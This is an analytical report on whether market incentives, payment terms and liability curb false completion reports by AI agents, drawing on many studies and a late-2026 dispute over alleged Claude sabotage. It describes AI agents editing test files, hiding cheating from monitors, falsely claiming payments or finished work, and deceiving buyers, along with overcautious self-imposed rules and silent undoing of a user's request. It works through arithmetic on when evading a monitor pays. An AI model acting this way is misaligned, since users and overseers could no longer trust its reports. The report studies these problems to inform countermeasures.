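*Models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade*, a reply to Greenblatt, accepts that the behaviour exists but describes it as more like a reflex than the pursuit of a reward. It points out that the behaviour persists even with users who clearly dislike it. If this account is right, a customer's complaints will not make an agent more honest during a job, so the developer will have to change the training.

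Greenblatt expects commercial pressure to fix part of the problem. For tasks similar to his own, he gave about a 70% chance that the behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year, and about a 45% chance that it would almost disappear. He expected the parts that are easy to notice and measure to improve fairly quickly, but thought similar behaviour would very likely persist on tasks where even experts disagree about the quality of the work.

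### Tests, hidden checks and rewards for honesty

Developers can make apparent success less rewarding by grading the work itself. In programming, they can run tests on the finished code, so the grade doesn't depend on how confident the agent's report sounds. But agents can cheat on tests too. *LEGO-RL* (2026), which describes a system for training coding agents, reports that before its developers added defences, agents edited the test files in 2.4% to 19.4% of cases and read the project's history, which can contain the solution, in 4.6% to 20.5%. The developers now withhold the tests until grading, undo any edits to them and hide the history while the agent works.

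Hidden tests help only if passing them means the agent did what the user wanted. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) requires instructions that make the task clear and tests that match those instructions. The researchers used an AI judge to remove training tasks that did not meet these conditions, which raised the share of good tasks.

Partial credit also reduces the advantage of pretending to finish. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes training in which an agent earns some reward for an incomplete solution if its code passes any of the tests. But the reward depends on the code, so an agent could earn the same credit whether or not it admitted that the solution was incomplete.

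*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) recommends grading the report separately from the work. The researchers found cases where tests passed even though the agent had not achieved what it reported. They also cite a project in which an AI model learned to add assurances of success, which raised its scores from AI judges without making it more accurate. They suggest checking each claim in a report against the record of what the agent did, much as Smyth and colleagues did for file reviews.

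Punishing false reports can teach agents to hide them better if honest reports earn nothing. *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) simulates a coding agent that earns nothing when a monitor catches it cheating. Concealed cheating spread on the tasks the agent could not solve, because honest work earned nothing there. In one simulation, where 30% of tasks were unsolvable, honest work became nearly universal before concealment took over, so a developer who stopped checking early would have concluded that the penalty worked.

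The paper describes two remedies. The developer can remove the flaws that let cheating earn a reward, or reward the agent for correctly reporting that it cannot solve a task. To see how the second remedy works, suppose completing a task earns 1, minus 0.3 for effort if the agent does the work honestly, and admitting failure earns 0.5. If the monitor catches 60% of cheating, an agent that cheats earns 0.4 on average. It would earn more by admitting failure on an unsolvable task (0.5) and by doing the work on a solvable one (0.7).

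However, if honest work reduced the agent's payoff by 0.6, the agent would earn more by calling a solvable task impossible. The paper's solution is for the developer to check a sample of the tasks the agent reports as unsolvable. The reward for honesty also depends on the monitor catching enough of the cheating. If the agent learned to hide cheating so well that the monitor caught only 20% of it, cheating would earn 0.8, more than either honest choice.

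In real training, OpenAI's rewards for admitting failure reduced false claims but did not eliminate them. Nobody has yet shown that grading each claim in a report makes agents more honest without making them less useful. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* warns that agents might learn to evade an imperfect report checker, as they can other graders.

Separate scores could help buyers even if developers did not train on them. The two agents that each finish 80 of 100 jobs would both score 80 for their work, but the honest agent would score 100 for accurate reporting and the other would score 80. A buyer could then see which agent to trust, without mistaking the honest agent's admitted failures for a lack of ability.

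## Experiments with AI sellers competing for customers

Knowing which agents report honestly helps only if buyers act on it and sellers respond. Researchers have begun to test whether they do in markets where AI models sell, and often buy too. These sellers are cheap to run and the experimenter can see what each one did, but in most of these markets they sell an abstract service or product, so the experiments rarely involve false reports about real work.

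### Sixteen rounds between AI sellers and AI buyers

Erlei and Meub used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 for every role in their simulations, which are the source of the code review example. Four sellers faced four buyers, either once or for 16 rounds. The researchers gave some sellers no goal (the default) and told others to maximise their own income, to be fair to the buyer, or to maximise buyer and seller income combined. Each seller also stated how it would treat every buyer, so Erlei and Meub could measure planned fraud even when nobody bought.

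In one-off markets without liability or verifiability, default and self-interested sellers always planned to do the cheap work and charge for the thorough work. They asked for 7 or 8 on average, and no buyer accepted. Only sellers told to maximise combined income attracted customers, and their average prices of 2 and 6 left them no profit. In markets with liability, every buyer made a purchase.

Verifiability produced an odd result. Self-interested sellers charged 5 and 9 on average, which gives the equal margins that should signal honesty, and no buyer came. Default sellers charged 4 and 7, which makes cheap work more profitable, and every buyer came, although cheap work at a price of 4 is worth less to them than staying out. Results like these led Erlei and Meub to conclude that buyers watched prices and ignored margins. (The buyers who stayed away were right to, as it happens, because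 the sellers with equal margins mostly planned to cheat as well.)

Over 16 rounds, sellers cut their prices and most customers started buying, but the fraud continued. The table compares undertreatment in these markets with undertreatment in the student experiment they copy, again for customers with big problems.

| Market | Students | AI, default | AI, own income | AI, fairness | AI, combined income |
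|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard, anonymous sellers | 73% | 100% | 100% | 2% | 6% |
| No safeguard, recognisable sellers | 64% | 87% | 100% | 5% | 3% |
| Verifiability, anonymous sellers | 53% | 100% | 97% | 0% | 3% |
| Verifiability, recognisable sellers | 36% | 99% | 100% | 2% | 13% |

The goal the AI sellers were instructed to pursue made far more difference than anything the buyers could do. Letting buyers verify the work and recognise the seller halved undertreatment among students but had almost no effect among default AI sellers.

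Competition did affect prices. Without safeguards, buyers paid default sellers about 4.6 on average, compared with 5.4 to 5.8 among students. In the same markets, a seller with any customers typically had about three of the four buyers, compared with one or two among students. Successful default sellers set an average price of about 5 for thorough work, so honest work would have lost them money on every big problem.

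Buyers also often accepted bad deals. Self-interested sellers whom buyers could recognise charged an average of 4.1 for work that solved only small problems. Buying at that price was worth about 0.9 to a buyer, less than the 1.6 for not buying, yet buyers bought 78% of the time.

Erlei and Meub describe the effect of reputation on income as ambiguous. With default sellers, total income over the 16 rounds was higher when buyers could recognise sellers (322) than when they could not (234). With self-interested sellers, income was lower when buyers could recognise them, at about 9.75 a round compared with 15 when they could not.

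Sellers' behaviour cannot explain the second result, though. Self-interested sellers undertreated every big problem in both versions, and buyers bought more often when they could recognise sellers, which should have raised income slightly. The published prices and earnings imply that about 53% of purchases involved a big problem when sellers were recognisable and about 31% when they were anonymous, although the design called for 50%. Sellers who always do the cheap work solve more problems when more of the problems are small.

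With an even mix, the same behaviour would have produced an income of about 10.7 a round with recognisable sellers and 10.1 with anonymous ones. The gap for default sellers would have shrunk from 5.6 a round to about 2. The undertreatment rates are therefore a better guide than the income figures, and they suggest that reputation helped a little with default sellers and not at all with self-interested ones.

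These markets used one model, the sellers knew when the game would end, and all four sellers in a market had the same goal. The simulations therefore show that competition did not make dishonest sellers honest, but they cannot show whether an honest seller would have taken customers from dishonest ones.

### When buyers can see the seller's goal

*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* reports an earlier set of one-off experiments with the same game that did let different kinds of seller compete. In most of them, the buyers were people. The AI model was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now old.

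When people had no safeguard and faced only AI sellers told to maximise their own income, 44% to 50% of them bought, compared with 66% of those who faced human sellers. Four AI sellers still earned more in total than four human sellers, between 5.2 and 10 points compared with 3.2, because most of the humans did not cheat. A business that cares only about profit would therefore choose the dishonest AI even though it puts some customers off.

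One version of the AI seller had seen data from the human markets. With verifiability, it copied the human sellers' habit of setting equal margins, charging 4 and 8. It attracted as many buyers as human sellers did, then gave all of them the cheap work. Theory assumes that sellers are honest when cheating earns them nothing extra, but this seller was dishonest anyway. Equal margins may be an unreliable sign of honesty if an AI model can learn the prices without the honest behaviour that usually accompanies them.

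In the last experiment, human sellers could delegate their decisions to Claude. Some could also choose its goal from the four that Erlei and Meub later used. Most sellers delegated, and a small majority of those who could choose a goal picked one that took account of the buyer's income. These sellers did not know that buyers might see the goal, so they probably did not choose it to attract customers.

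Buyers always saw the prices and whether a seller had delegated. Some also saw the AI's goal. The table shows the share of buyers who chose each kind of AI seller when sellers could pick the goal.

| Safeguard | Own income, goal hidden | Own income, goal visible | Combined income, goal hidden | Combined income, goal visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 11% | 20% | 58% |
| Verifiability | 49% | 14% | 15% | 44% |
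| Liability | 25% | 9% | 27% | 41% |

Without safeguards, self-interested AI sellers charged 3 and 5, while those maximising combined income charged 4 and 8. When sellers' goals were hidden, most buyers chose the lower price, and their average gain after paying was zero. When goals were visible, most chose the more expensive seller, from which they could expect to keep 4 if it did the right work and charged the right price. The market achieved 74% of its potential income with visible goals and 52% with hidden ones.

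This is the clearest case in these experiments of competition rewarding honest sellers, and it happened in a single purchase with no reputation at stake. It depended on buyers seeing a seller's goal that they could believe. The experimenters guaranteed that the AI had the goal shown to buyers. A real developer can publish a goal, but buyers cannot easily check that the agent follows it. Also, nobody told the agents in OverclaimBench to put their developers' profits first.

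Sellers as a group may also prefer to keep their AIs' goals hidden. Without safeguards, they earned the most, an average of 1.9 each, when every AI was self-interested and buyers could not see this. They earned 1.5 when they could choose the goal and buyers could see it. With verifiability, sellers too earned the most when goals were visible.

An AI seller whose goal leads it to do honest work may still report that work dishonestly. In simulations with liability, the AI that maximised combined income billed 92% of small problems as big ones, since overcharging does not change the total. The AI told to be fair billed correctly 98% of the time. A developer who wants truthful completion reports would probably have to ask for them specifically.

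### Backing a claim with money

A seller can also make a claim believable by staking money on it. Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, using OpenAI's GPT-4o for both buyers and sellers. The platform set the prices, and sellers chose whether to make a high- or low-quality product and how to advertise it. Buyers learned the true quality after paying and could leave a public rating.

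Sellers earned $4 for honestly selling a high-quality product and $6 for passing off a low-quality product as a high-quality one. With ratings alone, they made about 46 deceptive sales per run, or 13% of all sales. In the other version, sellers could back a claim of high quality with an $8 stake, called a warrant. A buyer could challenge the claim for $1 and collect the stake if it was false. With warrants, deceptive sales fell to 14 per run, or 3%. Average seller profit rose from 1,234 to 1,625, and buyers' benefit nearly doubled.

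With ratings alone, sellers cheated much less in Lei and colleagues' experiment than in Erlei and Meub's, possibly because Lei and colleagues' buyers always found out what they had bought. But the model and the game also differed, and Lei and colleagues ran each version only five times. They also cite an earlier experiment in which warrants reduced cheating by AI sellers facing human buyers.

The stake deters lying only if buyers find enough false claims. A seller who lies under a warrant earns 6 − 8*q* on average, where *q* is the chance of a successful challenge. An honest seller earns 4, so honesty pays better when *q* is above 25%. If buyers of a file review could prove only one false report in ten, the stake would have to exceed $20 to deter the same lie.

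In a further test, the researchers sent sellers messages about a price war. Deceptive sales averaged 9.8 per run without warrants and 8.0 with them, so the warrants had little visible effect. Lei and colleagues suggest that pressure on margins weakens the warrants' protection, but the test provides only weak evidence because it had few runs and the results varied so much.

### Training a model to win customers

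The sellers described so far followed instructions, and their underlying models stayed the same. Competition could change the models too, if developers train them on whatever wins business. El and Zou (2025) tried this in *Moloch's Bargain* with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B.

In the sales version, a model read a real product description and wrote competing pitches for it. Twenty simulated customers, played by GPT-4o-mini, said which pitch they preferred and why. The researchers then trained the model on the winning pitches and, in one method, on the customers' comments too. They did the same for election candidates' messages to voters and for social media posts about news articles. The researchers instructed the models to stay truthful, and GPT-4o checked messages from before and after training against the source material.

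The paper's headline figures are a 6.3% rise in sales with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% rise in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. Some of these pairs combine results from different models or training methods. Each pair in the table comes from the same model, trained with the method that included customers' comments. An untrained model would win 50% of contests against itself.

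| Setting | Model | Contests won after training | False or misleading messages before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False or misleading messages became more common in five of the six rows. Both models also used more populist language in the election messages and encouraged unsafe behaviour more often on social media. In one example, a trained model described a watch case as soft silicone although the product description did not mention silicone.

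The changes in sales are small. Llama's increase is about three more misleading pitches per thousand, and when El and Zou repeated GPT-4o's check on the untrained model, the count varied by more than that. When they described the simulated audience by age, income and similar traits instead of biographies, misrepresentation in sales still rose on average, but disinformation in elections did not.

Real people also preferred Llama's product descriptions after training, in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). But neither they nor the simulated customers received the product, so a false claim could win a sale with no chance of being detected and losing later ones. El and Zou note that real users might penalise fabrication, but the experiment does not show how much detection would reverse the effect.

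*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), the closest later test, trained Qwen3-8B to bargain over groceries and rewarded it only for profit. Training the seller moved the price in its favour by 35% to 47% of the gains from trade. An AI judge's rating of the seller's honesty fell by up to 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 4. With one training method, buyers paid more on average than the product was worth to them.

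It is less clear that dishonesty produced the profit. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues blocked all messages and left only price offers, trained sellers still got better prices, although in one condition the share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell from 63% to 2.5%. Buyers trained the same way lost nearly all their advantage without messages. The bargaining also involved no rival sellers, and the lies were mostly about the lowest price a seller would accept, where people expect some bluffing. The study supports El and Zou's general finding that training for commercial success can reduce honesty without anyone asking for lies, but it provides little evidence about reports of finished work.

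### False claims about past actions

A simulation of competing vending-machine businesses resembles completion reporting more closely. Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, analysed 2,583 emails between agents based on 13 leading models. Typically, four agents ran rival businesses at one location for a simulated year. The agents were told to run their businesses profitably, and their instructions neither encouraged nor discouraged deception.

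The researchers classed 12.6% of the emails as misaligned, meaning they contained a false claim, manipulation, a threat or a proposal to collude. About 65% of these made false claims, which a program checked against the simulation's records. Of the false claims, 84.5% were about payments or deliveries that had supposedly been made, which is similar to an agent reporting work it did not do.

The agents could have checked every false claim about a payment against their bank records. In 73% of these cases, the agent had opened those records within the previous simulated day. An AI judge reviewed the summaries of the agents' reasoning that were available for 131 false-claim emails and did not confirm an intention to mislead in any of them, though two other AI judges found a few such cases. Li and colleagues conclude that agents do not treat checking as a step before stating a fact. If so, developers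 would have to train agents to check first.

The study does not show whether agents profited from false claims. A model's profit when it ran a business alone did not predict how often it sent misaligned emails, but that profit measures ability, and the emails went to other agents in the market rather than to the customers at the machines. An agent's odds of sending a misaligned email were 1.65 times as high if the recipient had recently sent it one. The odds also fell by about 10% every 30 days over the year. Agents may have behaved better as they got used to one another, or may just have had less reason to negotiate.

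## How buyers of AI agents switch, pay and hold sellers liable

Companies that buy AI agents change developers, and many use several at once. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) reports a survey by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz of 100 senior executives at large companies. By January 2026, 81% of the companies were using or testing three or more model families, up from 68% less than a year earlier. Dataiku, which sells software for managing AI, reports that 55% of chief information officers had switched language models at least once. *Change* (Box, 2026) reports that respondents to the software company's surveys used an average of 2.3 model providers in 2025 and 3.3 AI tools in 2026, though a tool is not the same as a provider.

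A company that has already connected models from three developers can punish one developer by sending the next job to another. It can also give two agents the same job and compare the results, which sometimes changes opinions sharply. In an earlier survey that Wang and colleagues mention, software developers' net promoter score for Microsoft's Copilot (the percentage who would recommend it minus the percentage who would not) fell by 48 points after they tried a rival, Cursor.

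Market shares have moved too, but the published figures conflict. Wang and colleagues at Andreessen Horowitz put OpenAI's share of large companies' spending on models at about 56%. The website State of AI cites a Menlo Ventures estimate that OpenAI's share of companies' spending on model access fell from 50% in 2023 to 27% in late 2025, behind Anthropic at 40%. Andreessen Horowitz has invested in OpenAI and Menlo Ventures in Anthropic, but the two firms also surveyed different companies, so bias may not explain the gap.

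Better data come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use many companies' models through one connection. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) found that apps there commonly used several models at once, and that use of a new model rose quickly, then levelled off within weeks. Buyers may therefore settle on a model long before they could discover a failure such as a backup that never ran.

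OpenRouter's customers are unusually free to switch models. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) describes them as the most sensitive to price and capability, and says that large companies with negotiated contracts are absent from this group. It predicts that companies that have already tested a model inside their own systems will switch more slowly. It also finds that older models get used less because each app moves to newer ones, not because the apps lose users. The person who receives a completion report may therefore have no say in the decision to switch, and may not know which model wrote the report.

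### What keeps buyers where they are

Switching models sometimes takes little technical work. The trade publication VKTR points out that a business may only have to change some settings to send its requests to another developer's model. Switching takes more work when a company has written instructions and software around one model's behavior, which Dataiku says is common.

Many buyers also stay because they are satisfied enough not to switch. Companies in the Andreessen Horowitz survey kept using older OpenAI models because they had adopted them early and the models worked "well enough". About 65% of companies preferred products from their existing suppliers when these were available, citing trust, integration with existing systems and simpler purchasing. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) also finds that older versions of the open Qwen models were still in use after newer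 releases.

*State of AI* (2026), a study of OpenRouter usage, argues that the first model to solve a customer's problem tends to keep that customer, who builds routines around it, and that price alone explains little about which models people use. If that is right, a developer gains most from an agent that appears to solve the problem at the first attempt, and an agent that admits failure might not get another chance.

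### Honesty as a selling point

Buyers say they switch for lower costs, better capabilities or fewer restrictions. Dataiku names cost as the main reason. Wang and colleagues attribute Anthropic's growth to its most advanced models, particularly for software development. In their most relevant finding on honesty, some executives credited reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, with higher trust "through accuracy and explainability". But an executive can value accurate answers without checking whether an agent did what it reported.

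Individual users sometimes complain about false reports. The AI Downside's *‘Absolutely Horrendous’* (2026) collects comments from Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, after Anthropic released new models in September. One user described a Claude Opus model that ran a set of tests, searched the output for the word "PASS" and missed the tests that had failed. Some users in the same discussions said they were cancelling their subscriptions, but they also complained about tighter limits and higher costs. In the website's collection from the previous month, *'The Claude Pro Is Consumed Within an Hour'* (2026), users who switched mostly blamed usage limits, prices and models that developers had swapped without telling them. Because the website selected complaints, these comments cannot show how many customers left over false reports.

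Developers evidently think honesty is worth advertising. When Anthropic launched Claude 4 in May 2025, it said the models were 65% less likely than Claude Sonnet 3.7 to use shortcuts or loopholes on tasks especially prone to them. When OpenAI announced GPT-5 that August, it said the share of deceptive responses in conversations representative of real use had fallen from 4.8% with its earlier model o3 to 2.1% with GPT-5. Developers have continued this practice by publishing scores for false completion claims.

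Both launches also promised better coding and reasoning, so nobody can tell from later sales how much the honesty claims contributed. No published study appears to have tested whether more honest completion reports win or keep customers, although a developer could test this cheaply. It could give a random half of its customers a version trained to admit unfinished work, keep everything else the same, and compare how many customers in each half were still paying six months later.

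### The claims that Claude sabotages research

Reputation can reward honesty only if buyers' opinions reflect what agents do. A dispute in November 2026 shows how far opinions can spread without measurements to support them. On 24 November, the AI developer Pietro Schirano wrote on X that Claude models try to sabotage machine-learning research "at every stage". He also released an add-on that sent such work to OpenAI's or Google's models instead. MadRobot's *Anthropic denies Claude secretly sabotages developers’ AI projects* (2026) reports that the post had nearly 3 million views within days.

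Soon afterwards, the developer Astropulse posted images from two models trained on his own artwork. The one built with Claude looked worse after 24,000 training steps than the one built with Google's Gemini Neon after 4,000. He said he would stop using Anthropic's models until the company resolved the problem. Within days of the first accusation, at least one customer had left and another had made it easy for others to follow.

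In *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage*, Breunig (2026) wrote that the only evidence he had seen by 27 November was screenshots and personal accounts, with no full logs or repeatable experiment. His alternative explanation was that current models make many decisions without asking and do not always mention them. In his own experiments, Claude would take a passing remark as an instruction and silently change several settings before the next run. Telling it to change one thing at a time largely fixed this. He also warned against treating a model's apology as a confession, because models usually apologise to an angry user even when they made a good choice.

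One of the accusations did concern an unreported change. Jake Kozloski, who runs a dating service, said that Claude had agreed to add a rule about race to his product, then removed it without telling him. Pearl (2026), in *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’*, describes the log Kozloski published and cautions that this reading assumes his account is accurate. If it is, Claude misled him by omission, whatever one thinks of the product.

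Anthropic's spokesman, Edwin Arbus, denied that the company had trained Claude to sabotage work. He said some reports looked like "overcaution", where Claude sticks too rigidly to rules it has made for itself during a long job. But Anthropic had given users reason to be suspicious when it released Claude Fable 5 in June. It disclosed in the system card that safeguards would make the model less effective at some AI research and that users would not be able to see this happening. The company dropped the hidden limits after two days of protest and later called them a mistake. With Fable 5.2, it announced in advance that it had held back certain research skills during training.

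The June episode is encouraging because customers quickly changed a developer's behaviour. But the developer had told them what it was doing, so the probability of detection was close to 100%. The episode may also discourage disclosure, since a developer that kept quiet would probably have avoided the protest for longer.

### Measuring the claims

Xinya Du tested one version of the accusation within days, in *Does Task Framing Change How Claude Code Works?* (2026). Du kept the task and the model the same and changed only what he told Claude Code about the purpose of its work. In some sessions, Du gave the agent only the task. In others, he added that the code would become training data for a new AI model, and in some of those he also said that no human would review it.

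In the first experiment, Claude Code had to speed up small programs for graphics chips. An attempt succeeded if the new program ran, gave correct results on fresh data and was faster than the original. The success rate was 92% with the plain instructions and 69% when the agent read that its code was for a new model and that nobody would review it. This gap seemed to support the accusation, but it shrank to 7% on 36 new tasks, with a margin of error from a 25% fall to an 11% rise, according to the passages quoted in らぼまる's *Claude Code、タスク指示文の影響を予備検証* (2026), a Japanese news report. The second result was therefore compatible both with no effect and with one as large as the first.

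Du then expanded the study from 295 sessions to 855 and added a fourth description, in which a senior engineer would review every line and sign it off by name. *Don't ask your coding agent if it worked* (Zafar, 2026) reports that, with an hour to work, about nine in ten programs succeeded under every description. Sessions with the "no human review" instructions took 25% longer and needed 22% more steps than plain ones. The earlier experiment had stopped each session after 20 minutes, which affected some descriptions more than others and may explain part of the original gap. In a second task, Claude Code found and fixed a planted bug in all 162 sessions.

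This is fairly good evidence that telling Claude Code its work will help to train another AI does not make it do much worse on these two tasks, but it does not settle the wider dispute. The bug was so easy to fix that the second task could not have revealed a small difference. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Claude-Sabotage*, the first 295 sessions used Claude Opus 5.5, not Fable 5.2, which Anthropic had deliberately limited. Du also did not compare Claude with other developers' models or examine the projects that people had complained about. The scoring ignored what the agent said about its own work, which made the results more trustworthy but left them with no information about honest reporting.

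Du's study drew considerable interest, at least among programmers. By 4 December, its Hacker News discussion had 998 points, compared with more than 1,100 for a discussion of the accusations. But the first customers had already acted, and a correction may not bring them back.

Blaming developers for true reports weakens the reward for honesty, even if buyers also catch some false ones. Suppose buyers blame a developer for 30% of its false reports and 20% of its true ones. Honest reporting then reduces the chance of blame by only 10 percentage points. The developer has about as much reason to be honest as it would if buyers caught 10% of false reports and never blamed it for a true one.

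### More code, few more products

Buyers who distrust both reports and rumours may prefer to count what an agent produces. In software, at least, the most visible output is a poor guide to results. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers one year earlier, when fewer people had access to the tools. The table shows how much each measure grew among developers who had adopted all three types of tool: automatic code completion, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

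| Measure | Level after adoption, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

A buyer who judged agents by lines of code would conclude that they had multiplied output by 17, but the number of finished versions rose by 30%. The researchers also looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. More new apps appeared from mid-2025, but total use of apps in their first three months did not increase, and a growing share of new apps did not attract even a modest number of users.

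The gap does not mean that the agents' reports were false. Demirer and colleagues explain it mainly by the work that people still have to do, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate that AI output and human effort are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. In a simplified version of their model with one stage of production, suppose AI-written code *X* and human effort *H* both start at 1 and matter equally. Output is then

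*Y* = (½*X*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3).

If human effort stays the same, doubling the code raises output by 21%, and even an unlimited amount of code raises it by only 26%.

The study has some limits as evidence of agents' quality. The researchers did not assign the tools at random, though they found no sign that adopters were already following a different trend. They judged quality only indirectly, from ratings and downloads, and their data on finished products leave out software that companies write for their own use. Even so, reviewers are the people who would discover that an agent had skipped part of a job. If agents produce code faster than people can review it, each change may get less attention, and the probability of detecting skipped work could fall as visible output rises.

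### Paying by the token, by the seat or by the result

How a buyer pays affects what a developer earns from stopping early and what it loses by admitting failure. The table leaves out the effect on future business.

| Payment | If the agent stops early | If the agent admits failure |
|---|---|---|
| Per token | The developer bills for less work | The developer keeps the payment and may sell another attempt |
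| Per seat (a fixed fee for each user) | The developer saves running costs | The fee does not change |
| Per result | The developer saves running costs and still earns the fee if nobody challenges the claim | The developer loses the fee |

Payment by the token discourages honest failure reports the least, because the buyer pays even when the agent reports failure. But the buyer also pays for unproductive work. Dickson (2026), in *A coding agent’s harness can triple its cost*, describes a test by researchers at Shandong University of three harnesses, meaning the instructions, tools and other software around a model. They ran the same models in each harness on nearly 500 programming tasks. The cost per task varied by up to a factor of three, yet the success rates of the most elaborate and simplest harnesses were within five percentage points of each other (the third did worse).

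A fixed fee per seat protects the buyer from padding but gives the developer a reason to economise by limiting use, stopping jobs early or substituting a cheaper model. The August complaints about coding tools included usage limits and undisclosed model substitutions. Shahidi and colleagues also expect some providers to offer agents free, supported by advertising or bundled with other products. A user who pays nothing has no payment to withhold after a false report.

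Under payment by result, the buyer does not pay for failure, but this works only if somebody can tell an actual result from a claimed one. Intercom, which makes customer-service software, launched an agent called Fin in 2023 at $0.99 for each conversation it resolved. In its published definition, Intercom counted a conversation as resolved if the customer confirmed that the answer had helped, or if the customer left after Fin's last answer without asking for more help, which Intercom called an "assumed resolution".

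Under this contract, a customer's silence counts as success, even if neither the customer nor the company paying Intercom has confirmed that the problem is solved. Often it is solved, since people who get a good answer have little reason to reply. But customers also stop replying because they have given up, or because they believe a false statement such as "your refund is on its way".

In a hypothetical 1,000 conversations, Fin solves 600 problems, 250 customers ask for a person, and 150 leave with their problem unsolved. The company using Fin pays for 750 resolutions, including the 150 unsolved problems. The bill is $742.50, or about $1.24 for each problem solved. If Fin had told those 150 customers that it could not help and offered to transfer them, most would probably have accepted, and Intercom would have lost up to $148.50. The contract therefore rewards Intercom when Fin sounds as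 if it has solved a problem, whether or not it has, unless the company's own checks detect the failures.

The company using the agent is not charged if a customer asks for a person in the same conversation. If the customer telephones the next day instead, the charge stands unless somebody connects the two contacts. Even a full refund would return only 99 cents per failure, however much the failure cost the company. Zendesk, a competitor, used a stricter procedure in 2025. It waited until a conversation had been inactive for 72 hours, then had an AI model assess whether the agent had resolved it. The delay gives customers time to notice a problem, but an AI grader that reads only the conversation may accept a confident claim as easily as the customer did.

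A contract could also include a payment for honest handovers. Suppose the buyer discovers one false resolution in ten, gets the $0.99 fee back and charges a penalty *L*. A false claim then earns the seller an average of 0.9 × $0.99 − 0.1*L*. If the seller earns nothing for admitting failure, the penalty has to exceed $8.91 to make honesty more profitable. If the seller earns $0.30 for a handover, the penalty only has to exceed $5.91. The buyer would also have to check some handovers, since the agent might otherwise hand over difficult requests it could have solved.

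For some jobs, the buyer can tie payment to a result that doesn't depend on the agent's report or a customer's silence. A company could pay an agent's seller for processing a refund once its bank records show the money leaving, or for repairing a program once the company's own tests pass. A review that finds nothing wrong produces no such result, so payment by result suits the same jobs where false reports are already fairly easy to catch.

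### Warranties and the law

A buyer whose payment terms do not protect it may be able to recover its losses or arrange outside checks. The table compares the main options.

| Measure | Raises detection? | Penalises false reports? | Protects honest failure reports? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard disclaimer with a liability cap | No | Weakly | No | Buyers bear most losses |
| Warranty against false reports | Slightly, by rewarding buyers who look | Yes, if the buyer can prove them | Yes | Claims, disputes and higher prices |
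| Product-liability law | Sometimes, through access to evidence | Only for certain kinds of harm | No | Legal fees |
| Insurance | If the insurer tests the agent | Through higher premiums | Depends on the policy | Premiums and testing |
| The buyer's own acceptance tests | Yes | If payment depends on them | If the buyer scores admissions separately | Staff time and computing |
| Independent verifier | Yes | If payment depends on the findings | If the verifier scores admissions separately | A fee for each check |

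AI developers typically supply their service "as is" under their standard business terms and limit most claims to roughly the fees the customer paid over the previous year. A small firm that pays $2,000 a year and loses $100,000 because a backup never ran could recover about 2% of its loss. In the honesty-threshold model, a low cap means a small penalty, so buyers have to detect a larger share of false reports to make honesty the seller's better option. Large customers can negotiate better terms.

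Courts in many countries will not let a seller exclude liability for its own fraud. But fraud generally requires that somebody knew a statement was false or did not care whether it was true, which is hard to prove when a model produced the statement and no employee saw it. A warranty avoids this problem if it defines a false completion report as researchers do, by comparing the report with the log, regardless of intent. Under such a warranty, the seller also owes nothing when its agent honestly reports that work is unfinished.

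Some claims succeed without proof of intent. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay about C$650 in damages for negligent misrepresentation because its chatbot had wrongly told a passenger he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. The passenger could prove what the chatbot had said with a screenshot, and he discovered the error when the airline refused his claim. A buyer whose agent skipped some files may never discover the omission. The case also concerned the company that used the chatbot, not the developer of the underlying technology.

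Product-liability law makes producers pay for harm from defective products whether or not they were careless. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Courts can order a producer to disclose evidence and can sometimes presume a product was defective, which helps claimants who cannot inspect how an AI system works. But only individuals can claim, and only for injury, property damage, or loss of data they did not use professionally. A company that releases faulty payments software after a false review would have to rely on its contract.

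The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive to make other legal claims involving AI easier to prove, but announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. That same year, US senators introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products under federal liability law. Neither proposal targets false completion reports. Rules that punish harm also treat admitted and concealed failures alike if they cause the same damage, although an admission gives the buyer a chance to prevent the damage.

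### Insurance and outside checks

Insurance can spread losses that a contract leaves with the buyer. In 2025, the Canadian company Armilla began offering policies through Lloyd's of London that cover losses from AI systems that perform worse than expected. For example, Armilla says a policy might pay if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%. Such a policy requires somebody to measure performance at the start, which could help buyers detect misreporting. But it would not pay for misreporting that had stayed at the same rate since the first day.

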